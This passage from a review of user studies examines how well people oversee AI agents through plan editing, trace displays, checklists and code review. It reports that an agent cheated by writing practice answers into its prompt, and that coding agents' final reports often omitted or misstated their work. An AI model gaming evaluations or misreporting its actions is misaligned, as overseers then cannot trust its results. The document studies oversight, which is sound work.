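Across all six tasks, calibrated trust in the outcome was 64% to 66% in every group, and neither kind of involvement reliably raised the average share of correct outcomes. Planning added mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and controlling the execution also added effort. Participants with more experience of automatic assistants had slightly worse-calibrated trust in the outcome, with a correlation of about −0.2.

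Sessions of 30 or 40 minutes can't show how people handle approvals over months of use. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recalled worrying about permissions at first, then relaxing as the requests came to seem similar. Relaxing may have been reasonable, but the habit of approving will be hard to break if a much later request is different.

### Plans that change as the work goes on

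Participants in He and colleagues' experiment had to finish with the plan before the assistant acted, so they couldn't revise it in light of what the assistant found. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) describe Cocoa, a document editor for scientists with a built-in agent that finds and summarises research papers. Cocoa lets users move back and forth between planning and execution.

A user highlights a question in her notes, and the agent offers several plans. The plan she picks becomes an editable list of steps in the document. Each step has a switch that assigns it to her or to the agent. She can run the whole plan or one step at a time, as programmers run blocks of code in a computational notebook. When the agent reaches one of her steps, it waits for her. She can also open a finished step, remove irrelevant papers, add ones the agent missed, and run the later steps again.

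With this arrangement, the traveller could assign the search to the agent and keep the choice of train for herself. The agent would then have to stop and show her the fares. Cocoa in effect schedules her takeover in advance, so the takeover doesn't depend on her noticing a problem.

Feng and colleagues tested Cocoa with 16 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. Each brought two unfinished tasks from their own projects and did one with Cocoa and the other with a chatbot that used the same agent. Participants found Cocoa easier to steer than the chatbot and no harder to use. Seven researchers then used Cocoa in their own work for a week and valued being able to divide the steps between themselves and the agent.

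These results describe how people experienced the tool. The questionnaire covered ease of use, steerability and general usefulness. In the comparison, Feng and colleagues did not count the agent's errors or how many of them people caught. The chatbot also had no editable plan, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of having a plan from the benefit of changing it midway. The researchers acknowledge that a version with a plan fixed before execution would have been another strong baseline.

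Some of Cocoa's features could help or hurt an overseer. If an edit makes later steps incoherent, the system replaces them, which saves work but gives the user new steps to read. It also alerts her when a search fails or finds nothing, but not when the search returns a plausible list that lacks the most important paper. She would notice the omission only if she knew the field well. The participants in the Cocoa study probably did, since they were working on their own research.

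### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Watching an agent is the least structured form of oversight. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make, for example through preselected options or confusing wording. They built 16 mock websites for shopping, social media and video streaming, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people, who didn't know what the study was about, did eight tasks themselves and oversaw OpenAI's Operator on the other eight.

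The overseers watched recordings, with the agent's written plan in one panel and its actions in another. They could pause the video, signal approval by letting it continue, or signal disagreement by skipping the task. They could not take over and do the task differently.

In Tang and colleagues' table of results, supervision made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in ten of the 16 tasks and more likely in two. In the other four, everyone avoided it under both conditions. Averaged over the tasks, avoidance rose from 72% to 85% with supervision. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 tasks, but their table supports only ten.

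Some of that gain is probably due to the agent. In an earlier test without an overseer, Operator avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, an overseer could have avoided those 11 by letting the recordings play. The table averages the results separately for the two sets of tasks.

| What Operator did without an overseer | People avoiding the manipulation alone | People avoiding it while overseeing |
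|---|---|---|
| Avoided it (11 tasks) | 90% | 98% |
| Stopped to ask (5 tasks) | 33% | 54% |

The second row is more informative about human oversight, because the outcome there depended on the person's answer. Supervision still helped, but only about half of the answers were good. In a task where the site tried to mislead people into registering an account, 25% of overseers avoided registering, compared with 40% of people working alone. Only about a dozen people did each task in each condition, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

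Caution also contributed to the gain. Participants often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They escaped some manipulations this way without identifying them. Stopping is a good response to a suspicious website. But every website in the experiment was manipulative, so the experiment did not measure a false-alarm rate, and an overseer who stops just as readily on honest websites will leave many tasks unfinished.

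Participants noticed less when they oversaw the agent. They reported seeing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Eight described switching between the panels, often missing actions because the screen changed too fast. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Some looked only at the product it had selected. One accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then revisited the site and realised that they might be too small.

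Tang and colleagues chose the agent that had done best in their first test. With an agent that was easier to deceive, people would depend more on what they noticed themselves, and this narrowing of attention could do more harm.

Participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, and tended to accept its choices the rest of the time. Many wanted more confirmation requests, but in different places. They were happy for the agent to fill in forms, but objected when it chose among several reasonable products without consulting them. One suggested that the agent present the top three options and let her decide.

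### Where the experiments agree and differ

| | People | Agent's work | Compared with | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 48 | Live websites | Other oversight strategies | Problematic actions, corrections, trust |
| He and colleagues | 248 | Simulated tools | No involvement in planning, execution or both | Plan quality, correct outcomes, calibrated trust |
| Feng and colleagues | 16 in the lab, 7 in the field | Searches of research papers | A chatbot with the same agent | Ease of use, steerability, usefulness |
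| Tang and colleagues | 22 | Recorded runs | Doing the task alone | Manipulations avoided, awareness |

The experiments agree most on when people intervene. Chen and colleagues found that intervention depended on whether a risky moment stood out as one that required judgement, and people watching Operator became attentive when it asked them something. The currency task is consistent with this, since the missing trade never produced such a moment. Cocoa deliberately creates these moments by pausing at each step the user has kept for herself. If an interface instead offers a stop button throughout the run, the user has to find them herself.

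The two studies agree less about whether involving users is worth the effort. He and colleagues found that it added work and brought no reliable gain on average, whereas Cocoa's users felt more in control and found the system no harder to use. Cocoa's users knew their subject and had chosen the tasks, while He and colleagues' participants were paid an extra £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. Feng and colleagues cite He and colleagues' experiment as evidence that involvement in execution can significantly improve an agent's performance. The experiment did find a reliable improvement, but in only one of its six tasks.

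The baselines also suit different decisions. Comparing oversight of an agent with doing the task alone, as Tang and colleagues did, helps people decide whether to delegate at all, while someone designing an approval screen would want to know how often the same agent goes wrong without it. Neither comparison measures how well people operate the software after taking over from an agent halfway through a task. Specifying one action by hand, as in He and colleagues' experiment, is only a small part of that.

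The findings conflict most over plans. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions on live websites, but editing made the simulated assistant's plans slightly worse on average. These results can both be right, because a plan may restrain an agent whether or not people improve it, and preventing a problematic action is easier than getting every detail of an outcome correct.

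Whether editing helps also depends on how many plans are flawed. Among people who controlled execution, those who could edit the plan got about 9 percentage points more correct outcomes on the three flawed plans than those who couldn't, and about 3 points fewer on the three correct ones. At those rates, editing reduces the number of correct outcomes when fewer than about a quarter of plans are flawed. Most of the underlying differences are small enough to be chance, so the threshold is only a rough guide. But agents have become much better at planning since GPT-3.5-turbo, so an overseer who is invited to edit every plan now has more opportunities to make a correct one worse.

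## Experiments on how an agent's past actions are displayed

After an agent has worked unattended, its user has to use a trace of the agent's steps to decide whether the result is right. Researchers have tried replacing the usual long list of steps with flowcharts, summaries with citations, checklists and timelines. Some of these displays save time and make people more confident, but there is little evidence so far that they help people catch more errors.

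### Hidden assumptions in the aquarium task

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of the trace in Magentic-UI. The first appears to draw on the same twelve sessions as the Magentic-UI paper, whose participants worked for a large technology company. This time the researchers checked the results. Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in 1 of 9, the tuna recipes in 5 of 10 and the aquarium passes in 10 of 12.

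In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The log recorded three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser's cart held only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the appetiser section, although its heading was visible on the page.

The answer to the aquarium task depends on which prices the agent uses. The task is to work out how much a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets if they visit four times in a year. If an adult ticket costs *a*, a child's ticket costs *y*, the passes cost *m* and the two-year-old gets in free, the saving is 4(2*a* + *y*) − *m*. The aquarium charges different prices on different days and has separate prices for Washington State residents, and the agent often couldn't find the child's price.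 The table uses invented prices to show how much the agent's choices change the answer.

| What the agent assumes | Adult | Child | Saving with passes at $280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday visits, not residents | $40 | $30 | $160 |
| The same, with a guessed child's price | $40 | $20 | $120 |
| Weekend visits, not residents | $46 | $34 | $224 |
| Weekday visits, residents | $32 | $24 | $72 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. A family that sees only "You would save $160" can't tell that the agent has assumed where they live and when they will visit.

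In six of the real attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price, so it made an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Three people noticed that prices varied by day, but they disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest price or the weekend price. Only two learned that the agent had assumed they weren't residents. Magentic-UI prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

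The agent's assumption about whether the family lived in Washington was inconsistent, and in effect depended on the layout of the website. It assumed that they did at the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, and that they didn't at the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues scored leniently, accepting the agent's default choices unless the participant had specified something else, so an unnoticed assumption about residency didn't count as a failure by itself. Their totals also can't be used to calculate a hit rate, because they measure what the person and agent achieved together, and participants could edit the plan or try again. The closest figure is that three of six people noticed the estimated price.

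### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, so the second study tested three ways of summarising it. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, reviewed answers the agent had already produced. The full trace was always available beside the summary.

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. Clicking a box opened the relevant screenshot.
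- The citation display was a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside those the agent had completed, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

For a Friday train ticket, one requirement would be that the agent searched for Friday trains. For the museum passes, one assumption was that the family would bring no guests. A specification for the invented booking to Northport might include "Assumes that either station is acceptable", so that the traveller could object to Riverside.

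The researchers wrote the summaries by hand but followed the agent's account even where it was false. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, they ticked it. Software that builds a checklist from a trace could easily make the same mistake.

With each display, participants judged two wrong answers and one right one. They could also reply that they had insufficient information, which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

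| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers identified | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Right answers accepted | 11 of 12 (92%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| Average time on wrong answers | 427 s | 294 s | 542 s |
| Average time on right answers | 320 s | 574 s | 492 s |
| Average time overall | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

Each display was tested on its own two tasks, so the specification's apparent advantage in wrong answers may reflect harder tasks for the flowchart. People also spent longer with the specification and went back to the full trace more often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. The extra reading may have helped them as much as the checklist did. The times include thinking aloud and typing answers, so ordinary reviews would be quicker.

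On average, participants liked the specification best, narrowly ahead of the citations, and the full Magentic-UI trace least. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well they would support checking, they put the full trace first, because they thought they would need it even though they disliked reading it.

### A checklist linked to the trace

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues kept the full trace and attached a specification to it. Completed requirements were marked with a green tick, unknown ones with a yellow question mark, and those contradicted by the evidence with a red cross. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. The comparison interface showed the ordinary trace with a magnifier added.

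Twelve new participants, again from a large technology company, each judged four answers with each interface. Two answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the tasks and the order across participants, which removes the main problem with the previous study. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. The agent ran on GPT-5, a newer model than the GPT-4o used in the previous study.

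Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%. Judging by the counts, which have to be worked out because the paper's results table gives percentages and averages, this rise does not seem to reflect a small improvement in catching errors.

Each condition had 48 judgements, so 35 were right with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new interface. The table has no entry for correct answers that people rejected with the new interface, so they must have accepted all 24. The other 13 right judgements must then have been rejections of wrong answers. With the ordinary trace, the correct answers that people rejected have an average confidence of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which fits two ratings, a 1 and a 2. That leaves 22 correct answers accepted and, again, 13 wrong answers rejected.

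| Reconstructed by arithmetic | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Wrong answers missed | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Hit rate | 54% | 54% |
| False-alarm rate | 8% | 0% |

The published averages offer a check. Weighting the average time for each kind of judgement by these counts should reproduce the overall average. For the ordinary trace:

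(13 × 270.79 + 11 × 251.85 + 22 × 208.39 + 2 × 151.31) / 48 = 232.87 seconds

For the new interface:

(13 × 229.63 + 11 × 234.48 + 24 × 210.71) / 48 = 221.28 seconds

Both match the paper exactly. The same weighting also reproduces the average confidence ratings, 4.17 and 4.60. If people had rejected one correct answer with the ordinary trace instead of two, with the total of 35 unchanged, the average time would have been 233.67 seconds. If they had rejected three, it would have been 232.08 seconds.

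The whole gain in accuracy therefore comes from two fewer rejections of correct answers, which could easily be luck. If two rejections fell at random among the 48 correct answers, both would land in the same condition about half the time.

Confidence changed more. When people missed an error, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 3.64 with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the new interface. When they rightly accepted an answer, it fell slightly, from 5.05 to 4.71. People using the ordinary trace were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so doubt was a useful reason to look again. That difference disappeared with the new interface. If this result holds up, it is more worrying than the lack of improvement in accuracy, because people lose a warning that they may have missed an error.

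The green ticks may be partly responsible. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that wrongly confirmed requirements could have raised confidence because they are so visible. One participant complained that the system seemed completely confident in every tick.

### How much twelve people can show

The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations and corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

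| Effect of the new interface | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, errors caught | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, all answers | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence, errors missed | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The paper claims that people found errors faster, based on a fall from 271 to 230 seconds, but the interval for that change includes a slight slowdown. Only the interval for confidence in missed errors excludes zero, and it barely does. The other results are compatible with no effect or with an effect in the opposite direction.

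Even that result needs some caution. The results table contains nine such intervals. If the interface had changed nothing and the nine were independent, there would be a 37% chance that at least one would exclude zero. The interval was also calculated as if the two sets of 11 judgements came from separate groups, although the same people could have contributed to both.

The identical hit rates are just as uncertain. The margin of error on the difference is about 28 percentage points, assuming the judgements are independent. The new interface could have led people to catch many more errors, or many fewer, and still produced 13 out of 24 by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 64%, the researchers would have needed about 375 wrong answers per condition, or nearly 190 participants judging two each.

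The study is therefore poor evidence that specifications don't work. It does show that experienced users can miss errors with a full trace in front of them, with 22 misses out of 48 across the two conditions. The setup also made errors easier to catch. Half the answers were wrong, so suspicion was useful, and many participants redid the task themselves in the browser. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. Several participants said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life, particularly when little was at stake.

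### Finding a fact and noticing an error

Two other new displays produced much larger gains in accuracy, but on a different kind of task. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source program for watching several long-running agents, which it shows as workers in a pixel-art office. Opening an agent's desk shows its files, its terminal output, a timeline of where it spent its time, and a feed that separates its reasoning from its tool requests and their results. The user can also interrupt the agent or change its task.

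The study compared AgentGUI with Hermes Dashboard, the existing viewer for the same agent. Both programs contained the same kinds of information but arranged it differently. Eight participants each looked at one run in AgentGUI and another in the dashboard, and answered 14 or 15 questions about each. The questions covered the agent's activity, timing, files, terminal actions and faults. Participants had five minutes to explore each program, and the quiz told them where to find the relevant information.

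They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. One person's score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of the difference in accuracy. The difference in time is more convincing, even with eight people. Only six of the 256 ways of swapping the interface labels within participants give an average difference at least as large, which gives the reported *p* of 0.023.

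In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) found a similar improvement for coding agents. Their program, VibeTrace, draws an agent's steps as a tree. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. With VibeTrace, they got 95% right in an average of 44 seconds, compared with 76% in 100 seconds with an ordinary terminal log.

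People asked "Which file did the agent write last?" know what to look for and that the trace contains it. "Which step caused the failure?" is harder to answer, but people asked it still know that something failed. An overseer of the aquarium task gets no such question. She has to wonder whether the agent assumed she was a resident before she can look for the answer. The result may also be good, in which case there is nothing to find and she has to decide when to stop looking.

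A clearer layout mostly reduces what Hutchins and colleagues called articulatory distance. To recognise an error, a person must also compare what the display means with what they wanted, and a clearer layout helps much less with that comparison.

In one run in the AgentGUI study, the agent had to improve a prompt for answering medical questions. It broke its instructions by writing the answers to the practice questions into the prompt, and scored 100% on those questions but 42% on the test. A participant could quickly look up both scores to answer a quiz, but the study doesn't establish whether someone reviewing the run without a quiz would have noticed the cheating.

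VibeTrace helps most directly with faults that the software itself records, because it colours those steps red. One user could see at once which steps to open in an agent's research, because three were red. The first was a temporary limit on web searches that did no harm, and the other two had stopped the agent from saving its report. VibeTrace would not colour a guessed ticket price red, because the software would not record it as a fault.

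*WaitGPT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) turned data-analysis code written by GPT-4 into a flow diagram as the code ran. Each box represented an operation, such as filtering or merging, and small moving tables showed how the data changed size. Users could open the tables, edit an operation or ask about it. Twelve postgraduate students judged, as an overseer would have to, whether each of ten prepared analyses was free of errors. They used the diagram for half of the analyses and only the code and its comments for the rest. Six of the ten analyses contained errors.

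Converted into counts, the published success rates are 24 of 36 faults caught with the diagram and 21 of 36 without it. Participants accepted 24 of 24 sound analyses with the diagram and 23 of 24 without. The whole difference in faults caught came from one task, in which the code had sorted values as text, a mistake that can put 9,000 above 80,000. Five of six people caught it with the diagram, where they could easily open the table, and two of six caught it without. On the other five faulty tasks, participants caught 19 of 30 faults both with and without the diagram.

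The diagram did not help participants notice a missing step. One request was for the ten highest-paid current employees, but the code did not exclude people on leave. Four of six participants caught the error with the diagram, and five of six caught it without. The diagram showed only the operations in the code, so it had no box for one the model forgot. Ten of the twelve participants nevertheless reported more confidence in the results when they had the diagram.

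| | People | Task | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | Find facts about a run | 80% right | 93% right |
| Yan and colleagues | 20 | Answer questions about steps, errors and causes | 76% right | 95% right |
| Xie and colleagues | 12 | Spot faulty analyses | 58% caught | 67% caught |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 | Spot wrong answers | 54% caught | 54% caught |

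These studies used different agents, tasks and participants, so the pattern is only suggestive. Very easy tasks can also hide a difference between displays. *ReTrace* (2025) tested two visualisations of a model's reasoning. People judged 16 of 18 answers correctly with one, 17 with the other, and 17 from the raw text, which left almost no room for either visualisation to help.

### Detail and brevity

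A full trace may contain the fact that exposes an error, but people get tired of reading it. They will read a short summary, but it may leave that fact out. Suppose an overseer takes in only 40% of a trace that always includes the fact. She has a 40% chance of seeing it, the same as if she read every word of a summary that includes it 40% of the time. In both cases, she still has to recognise that the fact matters.

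*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages with logs of their actions in 5,851 real sessions. The messages referred to about one action in eleven. A language model that read only the final message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, measured by the number of actions of each type. These figures were no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so a message that mentioned few actions wasn't a sign of trouble.

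Much of that omission is harmless. Sessions averaged about 61 actions, and users don't need a sentence about every file the agent opened. Sessions also averaged about seven replies, so the agent may have reported some of the missing work earlier. But a useful summary has to include the actions that matter to the user, and an agent that has misunderstood the user may choose the wrong ones.

A specification is meant to avoid the conflict by putting a short list on top and linking each item to the evidence. It can also include what a list of actions omits, such as information the agent looked for and didn't find. One participant in the second Magentic-UI study preferred it for this reason, and said the other two displays projected confidence "when there really wasn't any".

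The linked version still had a lot of text and took time to learn. Two participants worried that a list with few or no assumptions was probably missing some, and several wanted a search engine to check for information the agent had overlooked. All participants thought, on at least one task, that the agent hadn't been thorough enough. A list can be short because the agent made few assumptions or because whoever compiled it recognised few. In these studies, researchers who knew the tasks compiled the lists. Software that had to find the assumptions itself might do worse, and a traveller reading an incomplete list has no way of telling that assumptions are missing.

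### Why a reasonable-looking process misleads

In the second Magentic-UI study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Checking the process is sensible, but many errors happen within steps that look fine. For example, an agent can visit the right website and read the wrong price. A flowchart of "find ticket prices, find pass price, calculate saving" would be the same for all four rows of the aquarium table.

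A hypothetical example shows why checking whether the process looks reasonable is a weak test. Suppose 30% of an agent's answers are wrong, and the process looks reasonable in 95% of runs that end in a right answer and 90% of runs that end in a wrong one. When the overseer sees a reasonable process, the chance that the answer is wrong falls only from 30% to 29%, which is little reason to approve it. When the process looks odd, the chance rises to 46%. An odd process is therefore a good reason to investigate, and participants did catch errors by noticing that the agent had skipped a necessary step.

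Experiments on single answers from language models had similar results. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged more of a model's answers correct when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards, even though they earned a bonus for accurate judgements. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on flawed chains of reasoning. Those who agreed with the model's conclusion, and trusted it more, tended to find fewer of the flaws. People were particularly poor at noticing missing steps, perhaps because readers fill them in themselves. Neither experiment involved an agent using tools, but someone reading an agent's trace could fill in missing steps just as easily.

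Agents' reports may make this worse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the reports with the plans the agents had stated earlier. In general the reports resembled the plan no more than they resembled the work, but they leaned further towards the plan as the work departed from it. Such a report could reassure an overseer who remembers the plan when she should be suspicious. The analysis can't establish how often the reports were false. When the researchers checked 99 claims by hand, they found no support in the log for 63, but their language model had accepted 37 of those, so they drew no conclusions from the model's judgements.

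People also tend to check what is easy to check. Participants in the controlled study often verified calculations, or confirmed that a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. Someone who did that for the aquarium passes could confirm the price on the screenshot, redo the sum, get $160 again, and not learn that residents pay less.

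## Experiments on errors that nothing on the screen signals

Unlike a family choosing aquarium passes, a programmer can test an agent's work by running it. But a program can run smoothly, pass its tests and still break one of its requirements. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people catch these silent errors. Participants caught fewer than half, and were usually confident when they missed one.

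### Lapses that people noticed afterwards

Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without much checking. Some realised only later that they had done this. One went back to careful checking after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, and another said that a busy person might not notice the lapse.

Other interviewees knowingly skipped checks when a task mattered little, when time was short, or when the AI had done well so far. One said the problem was discipline, not awareness. The paper's summary, that users recognised their lapses only in retrospect, therefore fits some interviewees better than others. Interviews also miss the worst cases, because people can't describe lapses they never noticed. Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment with planted errors.

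### Six short programs

In the experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each produced six short functions for managing classes and members. They had to use a coding agent, which edited the file directly. They could read and change the code it wrote, run it on their own examples, and ask the agent questions. They could also run "pre-merge checks", automated tests that the code had to pass before they could hand it over. They were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

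The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect that passed the checks, and one with an obvious defect that failed them. A comment with the failed checks explained the problem. Participants saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the second round.

Of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, participants recognised 32 (45%) and fixed 28 (39%).

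| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their other classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
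| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The overall rate depends heavily on which defects were chosen. Participants would have fixed 22% of the defects if the study had used only the three hardest tasks, and 57% if it had used only the three easiest.

The paper gives no comparable rate for the visible failures, which participants had to deal with before they could hand over the code. It also doesn't report how often people "corrected" code that was already right, so the hit rate can't be compared with a false-alarm rate.

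Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so people who delegate to agents every day hadn't necessarily learned to check the agents' work. The less experienced programmers weren't correspondingly less confident.

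### Where the checking broke down

Participants did some checking of their own, beyond the required checks, in all but six of the 71 tasks. The table covers the 43 tasks in which the defect survived.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not one that exposed the defect | 5 |
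| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In the refund task, for example, asking the agent to "check the code" is generic because it doesn't say what might be wrong. Testing a cancelled charge is more sensible, but it produces no diagnostic evidence because the program handles cancellations correctly. Entering a charge and an equal refund does produce that evidence, because the total should be zero but the faulty program returns the full charge. The programmer still has to realise that this total is wrong.

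Once participants had such evidence, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases. They had much more trouble thinking of the right test. An interface that listed untested requirements would therefore address a more common failure than one that presented test results more clearly. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest highlighting these requirements, but haven't tried it.

Some participants also delegated the checking. One had the agent write the tests, which the participant then ran. This can work, but an agent that misunderstood refunds when writing the program may misunderstand them again when writing the tests.

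### Feeling careful, acting carefully and catching the error

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work. *Behavioural oversight* is the checking an observer can see, such as running an example or reopening the requirements. *Effective oversight* is finding the defect and fixing it. In the experiment, each kind sometimes occurred without the other two.

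Perceived oversight was often high when effective oversight had failed. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place. Their average confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed after they saw their first-round results, going from 4.17 to 4.09.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing the same person's work on different defects. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. People who generally rated themselves highly didn't check more than others.

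Behavioural oversight also did not always lead to the correct result. In the five tasks where people misread their evidence, an activity log would have shown a relevant, well-chosen test, followed by approval of faulty code.

Effective oversight could look like idleness, so an employer who monitored keystrokes to find careless reviewers could easily pick careful ones instead. When participants fixed the defect, they spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or reasoning, but there is no way to confirm that from the logs. Typing speed and cursor movement didn't differ between the two groups of tasks.

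Successful tasks also took nearly twice as long, averaging 10.8 minutes instead of 5.8. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect, so the difference overstates how much longer people needed to find it.

Eye movements recorded by smart glasses didn't differ consistently between successes and failures. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people's eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they succeeded (147) than when they failed (167). But the sixteen people who had one success and one failure made about seven more fixations per minute when they succeeded. The overall difference therefore probably reflects differences between people, and can't be used to tell when someone has stopped paying attention. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't separate successes from failures either, and the pulse readings from the glasses were too noisy to use.

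### What made people look more closely

Overall, a visible failure didn't make people warier of the agent's next piece of work. Participants fixed about four in ten silent defects whether these came before or after the visible failure in a round. But the timing may matter. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after the visible one, and 1 of 11 when the agent got one task right in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

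The improvement between rounds was better supported. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They went beyond the required checks about as often in both rounds (92% and 91% of tasks), but recognised the defect more often in the second. Learning that they had missed something may have helped, but so may practice with the interface or a suspicion, which one participant mentioned, that the tasks contained traps.

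### From planted defects to daily work

Reviewing code was easier in the experiment than it is at work in some ways. As in the trace experiments, errors were unusually common, with the agent's first attempt wrong in four of the six tasks. The functions were short, whereas a programmer at work might review a change across 30 files. The requirements were also on hand, and participants were told that passing the checks didn't prove the code correct.

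Other conditions probably made people less careful. Nothing depended on the code, and one participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes. Participants worked on unfamiliar software, without colleagues to review the code or their own tests to run. A defect also could not show up later in use, whereas at work a member who never receives her refund will probably complain.

Planted defects also cover a narrower range than the errors agents make. All six silent defects were plausible code that mishandled a particular case. None involved an agent editing the wrong file, misunderstanding a program's purpose or giving a false report of its work. Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that current agents and larger projects need separate study. The 39% figure is therefore a poor forecast for any workplace. The finding that confidence is a weak indicator of whether an error remains is more likely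 to hold elsewhere, since people reading Magentic-UI's traces were also confident when they had missed errors.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

If people check too superficially, an interface could make them think before they accept the machine's answer. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of them. Participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal and replaced it with one that had a similar flavour but less carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave them advice that was wrong a quarter of the time.

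Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, participants had to ask for the advice, make their own decision before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the table combines them. It shows results from 199 participants for the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
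|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing bad advice, but they didn't improve results overall. Based on a calculation from the averages, people using these designs were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 72% for those who saw the advice at once. Resisting good advice probably offset some of what they gained by resisting bad advice.

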